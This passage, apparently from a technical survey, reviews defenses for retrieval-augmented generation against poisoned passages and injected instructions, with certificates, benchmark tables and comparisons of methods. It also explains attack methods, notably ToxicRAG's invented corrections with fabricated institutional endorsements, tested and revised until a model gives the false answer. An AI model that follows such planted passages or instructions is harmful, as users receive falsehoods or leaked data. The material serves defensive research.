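| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |

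With four planted passages, K2 could win by 5 votes to 4. The lead grows when k' goes from 2 to 3 because the third planted passage displaces a passage that voted for K2. A certificate for one value of k' also covers smaller attacks, because removing a planted passage brings back one clean passage, which can reduce the lead by at most one, and the lead required also falls by one.

An attacker who can edit existing passages is more dangerous, because they can turn a vote for Everest into a vote for K2. Each edit reduces the lead by two, so the lead among all ten passages must exceed 2k'. Here the lead is 7 − 2 = 5, enough for two edits but not three. On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues certified 71% of answers against one injected passage and 59% against one edited passage.

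The argument also assumes that planted passages cannot cause additional clean ones to be removed. A filter placed before the vote can break this assumption. For example, TrustRAG's clustering may discard a genuine article that an attacker has republished several times, in which case the vote loses more clean passages than the formula allows for.

If the model reads passages in groups, the position of a planted passage matters as well. A passage inserted near the top moves every later one down a place, which changes which passages are grouped together, so the defender has to check every possible placement and use the lowest τ. With ten passages, there are 10 placements for one planted passage and 120 for three.

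### Extending the certificate to keywords

RobustRAG's keyword method keeps the words that appear in enough of the separate answers, then has the model answer from those words. To certify this method, the defender works out which words an attacker could add to that final prompt.

Let n be the number of actual answers from the top k − k' clean passages, leaving out "I don't know," and let j be the number of planted passages that produce an answer. The threshold for keeping a word is then μ = min(α(n + j), β), and every word falls into one of three groups:

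- **Always kept:** words in at least μ clean answers.
- **Never kept:** words in fewer than μ − j clean answers, because j planted answers cannot raise their count to the threshold.
- **Attacker's choice:** words in between, which RobustRAG keeps only if enough planted answers repeat them.

The defender combines the always-kept words with every subset of the attacker's-choice words and has the model answer from each combination. The lowest score over all j from 0 to k' is τ.

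Suppose k' = 1 and seven of the nine remaining clean passages produce answers. "Everest" appears in six of them, and "Sagarmatha" and "K2" in one each. If the planted passage also produces an answer, the default settings (α = 0.2 and β = 3) give a threshold of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. RobustRAG always keeps "Everest." It never keeps "Fuji," which appears in no clean answer and can reach a count of only 1. The attacker can decide whether RobustRAG keeps "Sagarmatha," "K2," both or neither, so there are four possible prompts. If the model answers "Everest" to all four, τ = 1.

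The number of combinations doubles with each additional word. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat the certification as failed if the attacker controls more than 15 words, which would mean over 32,768 prompts.

The method works only if the threshold μ is greater than j. Otherwise, the planted passages can add a word that no clean answer contains, and the defender would have to check every word in the language. With α = 0.2 and one planted passage, this requires at least five clean answers. With two planted passages among ten, μ is at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, so any word that both of them produce passes. The default settings therefore can't certify robustness to more than one planted passage in ten. Higher values of α and β allow for more planted passages, but they also remove more genuine keywords.

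Xiang and colleagues' pseudocode lists only the words found in clean answers and has no explicit check that μ is greater than j. Anyone who reimplements the procedure should add one. If the original code also lacks this check, the certified accuracy reported for the keyword method may be too high.

### Extending it to decoding

RobustRAG's decoding method writes the token with the highest total probability only if it leads by more than η. Otherwise it writes the no-passage token, the one the model would choose by itself. Let A and B now be the totals for the top two tokens, counting only the clean passages. Each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so k' of them can change the gap between two tokens by at most k'. There are four cases:

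- If A − B > η + k′, RobustRAG always writes the top token.
- If A − B is at most η + k′ but greater than |η − k′|, the attacker can choose between the top token and the no-passage token, but can't introduce any other.
- If A − B is greater than 0 but at most η − k′, RobustRAG always writes the no-passage token.
- In any other case, the attacker may be able to introduce a token of their own, and the certification fails.

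If η = 4, k' = 1, and each clean passage gives "Everest" a probability of 0.9 and "Fuji" 0.02, then six clean passages give "Everest" a lead of 5.28. This is more than 5, so the next token is always "Everest." With four clean passages, the lead is 3.52, which is between 3 and 5, so the attacker can make the model fall back on its parametric knowledge. With three, the lead is 2.64, which is below 3, so the model always falls back on that knowledge.

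The defender repeats this check for every token. Whenever the second case occurs, the response splits into two possible continuations, forming a tree in which each path is a possible response. The lowest-scoring path gives τ.

If η is at least k', the fourth case never occurs, and the defender can always list the possible responses. But those responses may then rely mostly on what the model learned in training. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B answered 30% of questions correctly on Natural Questions but only 8% on RealtimeQA. Raising η sometimes improved certified accuracy on Natural Questions with several planted passages, but did not help on RealtimeQA.

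### RobustRAG's certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues certified RobustRAG with the setup from their attack tests, which used 100 queries per dataset and one planted passage among ten. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, then the certified accuracy.

| Model | Multiple choice, vote | RealtimeQA, keywords | RealtimeQA, decoding | Natural Questions, keywords | Natural Questions, decoding |
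|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% / 71% | 71% / 38% | 62% / 37% | 61% / 26% | 62% / 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78% / 69% | 64% / 34% | 61% / 31% | 56% / 31% | 53% / 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.4% / 69.6% | 56.4% / 37.8% | not tested | 54.2% / 37.0% | not tested |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, because one passage can control the whole answer. With the defense, certified accuracy was about 70% for multiple choice but no higher than 38% when the model wrote its own answer. Both formats used questions from RealtimeQA, so much of this difference probably comes from the difficulty of combining free text rather than from missing evidence in the passages.

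The true worst-case accuracy could be well above the certified figure. With Mistral and keywords, Xiang and colleagues proved a lower bound of 38% on RealtimeQA accuracy, but accuracy was 72% under each of the two attacks they ran. Either a stronger attack exists or the bound is too low, and these results don't show which.

Certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was still above 50% with three planted passages among ten, but it necessarily fell to zero with five.

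For biographies, a language model scored the responses from 0 to 100. Certified scores ranged from 24.0 to 51.2, compared with 59.4 to 71.2 for the same settings without an attack. Two of the certified scores are only estimates because there were too many possible responses to score. Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 and took the lowest, but a response outside the sample could score lower.

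All of these figures come from small samples and old models. With 100 queries, a certified accuracy of 38% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. A newer model might find the answer in more of the passages, which would give the correct answer a larger lead, but it would need its own certification.

### A guarantee that depends on the contradiction model

RobustRAG's certificate gives a definite result for each query. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it covers the choice of passages rather than the answer. Shen and colleagues call a method λ-robust if, with probability at least λ, the chosen set contains no planted passage.

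The proof first assumes a contradiction model that never makes mistakes. If fewer than half of the passages are planted, the clean ones make up more than half and do not contradict each other. Any contradiction-free set containing a planted passage must leave out every clean one, so it is smaller. The largest contradiction-free set therefore consists of exactly the clean passages.

Real contradiction models make mistakes, so the main theorem allows for two kinds. Let ε₁ be the chance that the model wrongly finds a contradiction between two clean answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a clean answer and a planted one. With m = k − k' clean passages, the theorem requires

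k′ ≤ k/5,  ε₁ < μ/m,  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below 1/2 (unrelated to RobustRAG's threshold), and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the probability that a planted passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

For ten passages, two of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the guarantee requires a contradiction model that wrongly finds contradictions between clean answers at most 3.1% of the time and misses real ones at most about 23% of the time. With 100 passages, 20 of them planted, the limit on false contradictions falls to 0.3%. Retrieving more passages strengthens the guarantee but requires a more accurate contradiction model.

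The theorem guarantees little in the usual case of ten passages. The proof bounds one part of the failure probability by exp(−μ(m − 1)/6), which is more than 0.5 for any allowed μ when k = 10. With μ = 1/4, this bound falls below 5% only at around 90 passages, far more than the 20 or so for which a computer can check every subset. For small k, Shen and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 random contradiction graphs per setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. Planted passages rarely got into a largest set until there were about three among ten passages, or seven among twenty.

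The proof and simulations both assume that the contradiction model's mistakes are independent. Shen and colleagues' adaptive attack breaks this assumption, because an answer like "Everest or Fuji" can seem consistent with every clean answer at once.

For larger numbers of passages, ReliabilityRAG draws small samples and compares the answers each sample produces. If planted passages make up a share w of the total weight, a sample of two contains only clean passages with probability (1 − w)². In an example from Shen and colleagues, w is 0.1 and this probability is 81%. With 20 samples, the chance that fewer than half are clean is at most 2.1%, so they put the probability of a robust answer at 97.9% or more.

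This figure assumes that the last step succeeds whenever at least half of the samples are clean, which roughly matches the case of a perfect contradiction model. The theorem for imperfect models requires at least 80% of the samples to be clean, and the same formula then gives a failure bound of 99.6%, which is no real guarantee. In Shen and colleagues' tests with 50 passages, a planted passage at rank 1 had a weight of about 0.1, and on RealtimeQA it stayed in the final selection more than half the time.

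### Limiting the shift of an embedding

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far planted passages can move an embedding, the vector that represents a text's meaning. The method retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 subsets of three. It represents each subset by joining its three passages' vectors end to end, then measures the angles between subsets. For each subset, it finds the smallest angle that takes in more than half of all the subsets, and it chooses the subset for which that angle is smallest. The answering model receives a weighted average of the chosen passages' embeddings instead of their text. For closed models, a separate open model turns this average back into text.

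The proof uses the fact that any two majorities overlap. Suppose one majority of subsets lies within an angle R of the choice made without an attack, and another lies within R of the choice made under attack. At least one subset belongs to both, so the two choices are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact center is slow, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation that raises the limit to 3R.

The reported limits under attack range from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the larger limits allow the planted passages to change the meaning almost completely. Even a small limit would not guarantee a correct answer, because "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Fuji" can have similar embeddings, and the proof does not connect the angle to the correctness of the response.

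Tan and colleagues write that they "do not assume strict geometric separability" between clean and poisoned passages. But in their appendix, they assume that most of the clean subsets lie inside a ball and that every subset with a poisoned passage lies outside a larger one, and they call this condition necessary. The two statements are consistent if they refer to different claims. The limit on the angle follows from the overlapping majorities alone, but the claim that the method chooses clean passages needs the separation, so that claim fails when a planted passage has nearly the same embedding as a genuine one.

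The certificate also requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets of three are clean, but with two only 20 are, so the default settings cover only one planted passage. In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues poisoned four of 20 passages. That leaves only 560 of the 1,140 subsets clean, so the certificate doesn't apply to the limits they report there. They also estimated those limits from a random sample of subsets, which can make a limit look smaller than it is.

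PRA-RAG did well against the attacks it was tested on. With Mistral 7B and one planted passage among eight, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 3% on HotpotQA. But its accuracy under attack on HotpotQA was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG for poisoned facts and did not address prompt injection.

### Guaranteeing a clean set of passages

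Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove that under certain conditions their filter gives the model only clean passages. The filter uses an encoder that is separate from the answering model:

1. Record the encoder's internal state for the question alone, then for the question with each passage. The difference is that passage's shift.
2. Keep the dimensions that change most, shorten unusually long shifts, and subtract the average shift from each one to remove what the passages have in common. The result is the passage's residual.
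3. Find the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Score each passage by the angle between its residual and this point, and by the angles to its nearest neighbors.
4. Discard passages with scores above a cutoff, and give the model the best of the rest, up to half of the number retrieved.

The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the passages are planted, that the clean residuals lie close together, and that every planted residual is at least a certain distance from every clean one. If the gap is large enough, the model receives ⌈k/2⌉ passages, all of them clean. The theorem therefore assumes the hardest part of the problem, that the encoder represents false passages differently from clean ones. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it will not do so for every false document.

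The gap has to be very large. Subtracting the average makes the residuals add up to zero, so with one planted passage among ten, the nine clean residuals must cancel the planted one. The theorem also requires the average clean residual to be longer than 1.25 times the greatest distance between any two clean residuals. Together, these conditions mean the planted passage's shift must be more than 12.5 times as far from the average clean shift as any two clean shifts are from each other. A genuine passage with one changed fact is unlikely to stand out that much.

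The filter also reduced attack success in tests, whether or not the theorem's conditions held. With one PoisonedRAG passage among ten and Mistral 7B as the answering model, attack success fell from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions and from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA, while clean accuracy fell by 2 and 5 points, respectively. Clean accuracy fell more with Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

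Quan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the defender's encoder. They also tested attackers who knew the algorithm and used their own encoder to choose the most promising of 50 ready-made passages for each query. Attack success on HotpotQA rose to at most 11%. But choosing among 50 passages is a much weaker attack than optimizing the text step by step, and they leave defending against attackers who can query the defender's encoder as an open problem.

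### What a certificate cannot provide

No certificate based on the retrieved text alone can protect a query when planted passages outnumber the useful ones. Suppose three genuine passages say Everest is the highest mountain and three planted ones say Fuji is. If Fuji were actually the highest, an attacker could plant the three Everest passages, and the system would receive exactly the same text. It would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Adding more planted passages makes this worse.

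Irrelevant passages don't count toward the clean majority, so a company whose corpus has only one document on a subject can't get a certificate against even one planted passage.

A certificate also can't show that a live answer is correct. Xiang and colleagues' procedure starts with passages known to be clean and compares the possible responses with a reference answer, and an operator with a live query has neither. The operator can still check whether an attack could have changed the result of a vote. If at most k' of the retrieved passages are planted and the winner leads by more than 2k' votes, the system would have given the same answer without the attack. But the operator has to guess k', and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker planted more than k' passages.

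Finally, an answer can be stable and wrong. If eight of the ten retrieved pages still give last year's amount for a government benefit, the outdated answer wins by 8 votes to 2, a lead too large for two planted passages to overturn.

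## Weighing passages against what the model already knows

Defenses that only compare the retrieved passages with each other ignore the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. If all ten passages name Mount Fuji as the highest mountain, no vote among them can produce the right answer, but a model that learned about Everest in training could still give it. However, parametric knowledge may be out of date, so a system that always prefers this knowledge to the passages will reject not only a lie about Everest but also every true report of something that changed after training.

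### When each should win

Suppose the model's own answer has probability p of being correct, and the passage's answer has probability c. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − pc. When they disagree, the chances are:

- model right: p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)
- passage right: c(1 − p) / (1 − pc)

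The remainder is the chance that both are wrong. The better choice is whichever of p and c is higher.

Suppose a typical web page is correct with probability c = 0.8. When asked to name the highest mountain, a model might be correct with probability p = 0.99. If the page contradicts the model, there is a 95% chance that the model is right and a 4% chance that the page is. The model can only guess how many points a basketball player scored last week, so p might be 0.1. If the page contradicts that guess, there is a 78% chance that the page is right and a 2% chance that the model is.

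Both numbers are hard to estimate. A model can assign a high probability to a fact that has since changed. Attackers also choose which questions to target, so a source that is 80% accurate overall may be much less reliable on those questions.

### What undefended models do

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how models handle such conflicts. They used 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the passages, for example by multiplying a number by a factor of 0.1 to 10 or replacing a name with a similar or absurd one. The table covers cases where either the model's first answer or the passage was right, but not both.

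| Model | Followed a false passage | Kept its own correct answer | Followed a true passage | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |

The models rarely rejected a true passage, but most of them often replaced a correct answer with a false one. All six models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

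The models followed a passage less often when its answer was far from their own, so an attacker does better with a plausible falsehood than an absurd one. They also followed it less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. A 10-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the passage by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. The effect is in the direction the rule above requires, but it is weak.

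Wu and colleagues also tried using these probabilities to choose between answers. The model answers with and without the passage, and the system converts each answer's average token probability to a percentile and keeps the answer with the higher one. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, but errors from ignoring a true one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

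Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common false passages are. They made up about half of the conflicts in this test, and the correction prevented about 39 errors per 100 false passages while causing about 13 per 100 true ones. At those rates, it would cause more errors than it prevented if fewer than a quarter of conflicts involved a false passage. Rejecting a true passage can be especially harmful on news questions, which the models answered correctly only 6% to 11% of the time without a passage, compared with 91% to 97% with a correct one.

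### Astute RAG

Retrieved passages often conflict with what the model already knows, even without an attacker. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions. Roughly 70% of the passages did not contain the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 19.2% of the questions correctly either with retrieval or without it, but not both. Its answer without retrieval was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts, so always trusting either source would fail in about half of them.

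Their method, Astute RAG, has the model examine the conflict explicitly:

1. Ask the model to write a passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. Add this to the retrieved passages, and label each one as coming from memory or retrieval.
3. Have the model group the passages that agree, separate the groups that conflict, and drop irrelevant text. The system can repeat this step.
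4. Have the model propose an answer for each group, then choose one by comparing the groups' sources, thoroughness and number of supporting passages.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) adds the model's stated confidence to the criteria in step 4.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model answered Zachary Levi from memory. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and most of the others were irrelevant. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly chose Lee. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the rule above could not use them as probabilities.

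Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of conflicts. Over all the questions, Claude's accuracy was 61.7% with Astute RAG, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 54.5% without retrieval. In a separate test where none of the passages were helpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model without retrieval, while Astute RAG nearly matched it. By default, the method combines steps 3 and 4 in one call, and Wang and colleagues report that it adds less than 5% to the cost. They warn that it may work less well with weaker models, and their experiments did not include deliberate attacks.

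### TrustRAG's second stage

TrustRAG applies a similar procedure to the passages that remain after its clustering filter. The model first writes either fewer than 50 words from memory or "I don't know." It then combines this text with the passages, discarding any that conflict with the best-supported information or dictate an answer. The final prompt presents the result and the model's own knowledge separately, includes a warning that the outside information may be unreliable, and requests the best answer. This requires three model calls and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

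The second stage protects against a lone planted passage, which the clustering usually misses. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with one PoisonedRAG passage among five. The full system was 82% accurate, and the attack succeeded 9% of the time. Without the text the model writes from memory, accuracy fell to 50% and attack success rose to 34%.

The stage also reduced the success rate of injected instructions on HotpotQA from 37% to 3% with GPT-4o. However, the prompt contains a typical template for such instructions, with blanks for the question and answer, so a good result on instructions that follow the template does not show how the defense would handle different wording.

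The tests also favor relying on what the model already knows. When all five passages were poisoned, TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B still answered 83% of Natural Questions correctly, more than the 71% that ordinary RAG achieved with clean passages. The poisoned text could hardly have supplied the correct answers, so the model must have known most of them already. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 55%. Such questions cannot measure how often TrustRAG would reject accurate passages about events too recent for the model to know.

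### Written rationales

InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages lead to an answer before giving it. If four passages name Everest and one names Fuji, the model might note that the Fuji passage conflicts with the others. Developers can train a model to write these explanations or put instructions and examples in the prompt. The method has no separate step for recalling what the model already knows, so if every passage names Fuji, an explanation faithful to them will support Fuji.

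Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, using the training-free version of InstructRAG. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success, with one or all five of the retrieved passages poisoned.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, one | Llama 3.1 8B, five | GPT-4o, one | GPT-4o, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26% / 73% | 2% / 98% | 56% / 39% | 20% / 80% |
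| InstructRAG | 58% / 37% | 27% / 69% | 53% / 39% | 13% / 83% |
| Astute RAG | 77% / 11% | 61% / 29% | 82% / 6% | 76% / 24% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% / 9% | 83% / 2% | 83% / 4% | 81% / 1% |

Rationales helped Llama considerably but did nothing for GPT-4o. The two methods that drew on the model's memory did much better with both models.

### One instruction at the top of the results

Astute RAG did far worse in some of Shen and colleagues' tests of ReliabilityRAG. The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA with Llama 3.2 3B and ten passages, one of them planted.

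| Method | No attack | Instruction at rank 1 | Instruction at rank 10 | False text at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64% | 48% | 13% | 51% |
| InstructRAG | 66% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Astute RAG | 66% | 3% | 5% | 36% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% | 67% |

Both methods that ask the model to reason about the passages did much worse than no defense when the instruction was at rank 1. Shen and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One likely reason is that Astute RAG puts the text from memory and all the passages into one prompt, so an instruction in any passage can affect how the model groups the evidence and which answer it picks, and a small model may be especially likely to follow it.

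Results with other models support this explanation. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, Astute RAG was 58% accurate when an instruction was placed at rank 1, compared with 31% for ordinary RAG. In Zhou and colleagues' instruction test on the same questions, Astute RAG scored 70% with Llama 3.1 8B, and ordinary RAG scored 4%. The defense can help or hurt depending on the model and the attack, so developers should test it with the model they will deploy.

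### Answering again without each passage

The defense by Kumar and colleagues that trains the retriever on false passages also has a second layer, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP). It measures how much each passage affects the answer:

1. Have the model answer with all k passages.
2. Remove one passage at a time and have the model answer again, for k more answers.
3. For each passage i, compute sᵢ, the cosine similarity between the original answer and the answer without that passage.
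4. Compute ΔHᵢ, the amount by which removing the passage lowers the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty.
5. Remove the passage with the highest score Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ), and answer from the rest.

Suppose the model answers "Fuji" because of one planted passage among five. Without that passage, it answers "Everest." If the similarity between the two answers is 0.6 and entropy falls by 0.3, the passage scores 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. Removing any of the other four doesn't change the answer, so their scores are near zero, and ZKIP removes the planted passage.

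If two planted passages name Fuji, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither stands out. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose removing several passages in turn, but they have not reported results for this approach. ZKIP can also remove a true passage that no other passage supports. If only one page reports a new chief executive, leaving it out changes the answer back to the old name, which gives the page a high score. The method may also miss small changes, because answers that differ by one year have similar vectors.

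ZKIP reduced attack success to zero on Natural Questions with 10% and 30% of the examples poisoned. But without ZKIP, the attacks succeeded at most 10.1% of the time, and the samples were as small as in the tests of the trained retriever. Kumar and colleagues did not test PoisonedRAG and excluded injected instructions from their scope. With k = 5, the method needs six model calls instead of one, though a developer who runs the model locally can process the five extra answers as a batch.

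### Attacks that pose as corrections

A passage that only asserts a falsehood doesn't explain why it conflicts with the model's existing answer. Some attackers explain the conflict by claiming that the model's answer used to be correct but is now outdated. They are trying to make p in the rule above look low.

In CorruptRAG, the attacker writes a passage that describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. The attacker can use a fixed template or have a language model reword it. AuthChain instead builds a chain of supporting evidence and attributes the claim to an authority.

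*ToxicRAG* (September 2026) combines these ideas in a paragraph of up to 220 words. The attacker has a language model invent events that overturned the accepted answer and list up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. The attacker then tests the paragraph by having a model answer the question from it alone, and revises it up to twice if the model doesn't give the false answer. For a question about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the paragraph correctly states that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, but falsely claims that newly cataloged studio contracts corrected the error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

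The *ToxicRAG* experiments allowed each attack one document per question, with k = 5. The table gives the range of attack success across four models with four to eight billion parameters.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
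| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Reworded corrections and appeals to authority clearly beat plain assertion, but the order of the top three attacks is uncertain. The experiments used separately drawn sets of questions and a single run for each attack. When ToxicRAG was run again on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B and the same main settings, its success rate fell from 88% to 71%. That 17-point drop is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain.

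The corpora were also tiny. The Natural Questions corpus had at most 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the retrieved text was planted, some of it for other questions. The experiments included no defenses, but in Zhang and colleagues' larger benchmark, Astute RAG failed to stop most attacks that used reworded CorruptRAG passages.

True corrections have the same form. In 2006, an accurate article on Pluto would have mentioned its long-standing status as a planet, described the vote that changed it, and cited the International Astronomical Union. A filter that rejected every passage of this kind would block the updates that retrieval is supposed to provide.

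### Dates, refusals and visible disagreement

Dates can expose some false corrections. Suppose a page claims that a 2019 survey found that Fuji is the highest mountain, and the model's training data run to 2025. News that important would almost certainly have appeared in the training data, so if the model has no knowledge of it, that is strong evidence against the page. This test doesn't work for a change that supposedly happened after training, and an attacker can choose a later date to avoid it. In that case, the system could search the websites of the institutions that the page cites. It should also take a page's date from its own crawling records, because an attacker can write any date into the text.

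Sometimes the system should give neither answer. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the passage is the better choice, but after a disagreement it is right only 32% of the time, and both answers are wrong 48% of the time. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a refusal does neither, the system should answer only when its best answer has a probability above w/(1 + w). With w = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the system would accept the page on last week's basketball game, which has a 78% chance of being right. With w = 9, the threshold is 90%, and the system would refuse to answer.

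Besides losing answers, a system that refuses whenever its sources conflict lets an attacker block a question just by planting a contradiction. Using probabilities makes this harder. In the earlier example, a single page naming Fuji would leave Everest at 95%, which is high enough for the system to answer even with w = 9.

The system can also show the user the disagreement. It might answer "Everest" and add that one recent page names Fuji, with a link and the date it first found the page. This gives the user something to check, but it also publicizes the attacker's claim and can make a settled question look open. Showing the disagreement is more useful when the evidence is closely balanced or a mistake would be dangerous.

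In one of their drug questions, for example, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 45 mg when given a passage altered to contain that figure. A system that chose either answer would have been wrong, but showing both would have given the user a reason to look up the dose.

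## Stopping instructions hidden in passages

The defenses described so far mainly protect the answer. An attacker may be after something else, such as the user's search history, and can place the injected instruction in an email or a file that no retriever fetched. Developers of chatbots and AI agents (systems that can use tools such as email or a browser) have therefore built general defenses against prompt injection, which RAG developers can also use.

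### The general defenses

The easiest approach is to mark untrusted text in the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) notes that defenses in the prompt still rely on the model to tell data from instructions.

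A developer can also train the model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ and SecAlign put the user's request and the data in separate parts of the prompt, then train the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction. StruQ makes the response to the original request more likely, and SecAlign also makes the response to the injected instruction less likely. Instruction hierarchy training teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a retrieved passage.

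An injection classifier is a separate model that checks the text before the main model processes it and flags likely attacks. PromptGuard, for example, is a small model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. DataSentinel, a related detector, prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the passage, then flags the passage if the model fails to repeat the key.

Other designs keep untrusted text from determining which actions the system takes. In a dual-model system, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the first model write a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

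### Results against three attacks

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, tested general and retrieval defenses on the same RAG systems. They used six corpora, retrieved five passages per question, and planted enough text that about 95% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. Their own defense, CleanBase, cleans the corpus before anyone asks a question. It links documents whose vectors are unusually similar and removes every group of three or more that are all linked to each other.

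The table shows attack success without and with each defense. The false statements are PoisonedRAG passages, and the refusal-inducing passages contain an instruction to refuse. "Untested" means that no study behind the table measured that combination.

| Defense | Injected instruction | False statement | Refusal-inducing passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking text (Spotlighting) | as low as 1% with the defense, on agent tasks | untested | untested |
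| Training (MetaSecAlign; SecAlign for refusals) | 84.5% → 30.7% | 52.7% → 39.8% | 53% → 7% |
| Classifier (PromptGuard) | 84.5% → 5.0% | 52.7% → 18.5% | untested |
| Secret-key test (DataSentinel) | 84.5% → 59.3% | 52.7% → 52.0% | untested |
| Corpus cleaning (CleanBase) | 84.5% → 6.3% | 52.7% → 8.3% | untested |
| Filter plus model's knowledge (TrustRAG) | 84.5% → 9.2% | 52.7% → 10.2% | 85% → 1% |
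| Isolation and voting (RobustRAG) | 94% → 28% | 62% → 31% | 85% → 53% |
| Comparison with model's knowledge (Astute RAG) | 94% → 42% | 62% → 58% | 85% → 8% |

The figures that start from 84.5% or 52.7% are Jin and colleagues' averages over the six corpora. Those that start from 94%, 62% or 85% come from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on Natural Questions. The Spotlighting figure comes from a study of adaptive attacks described below, and the SecAlign figure comes from the jamming study by Shafran and colleagues. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Dual-model and CaMeL-type systems have no row because they restrict actions, and all three columns measure answers.

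PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of clean documents, despite its apparently strong results. On HotpotQA, it caught every PoisonedRAG passage but also flagged 57.5% of the clean ones. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it flagged only 0.3% of clean documents but missed 57.2% of the PoisonedRAG passages. PromptGuard may therefore be reacting to features that many ordinary documents share. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of clean documents but missed 70% of the injected instructions and 98% of the PoisonedRAG passages.

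TrustRAG's clustering left most of the simplest injected instructions in place, and about 79% of the passages that reached the model were still the attacker's. The attack still rarely succeeded, so the protection probably came from TrustRAG's second stage, which draws on the model's own knowledge. That share of planted passages also partly explains why RobustRAG did poorly, since voting can't help when the attacker controls most of the votes. Xiang and colleagues had found attack success rates of 15% or less, for both instructions and false statements, when one passage in ten was planted.

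Newer false statements are harder to outvote. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* tested a defense like RobustRAG against a reworded version of CorruptRAG, which presents the falsehood as a correction. A single poisoned passage still succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions, 34% of HotpotQA and 29% of MS-MARCO targets.

### Obeying a passage and believing it

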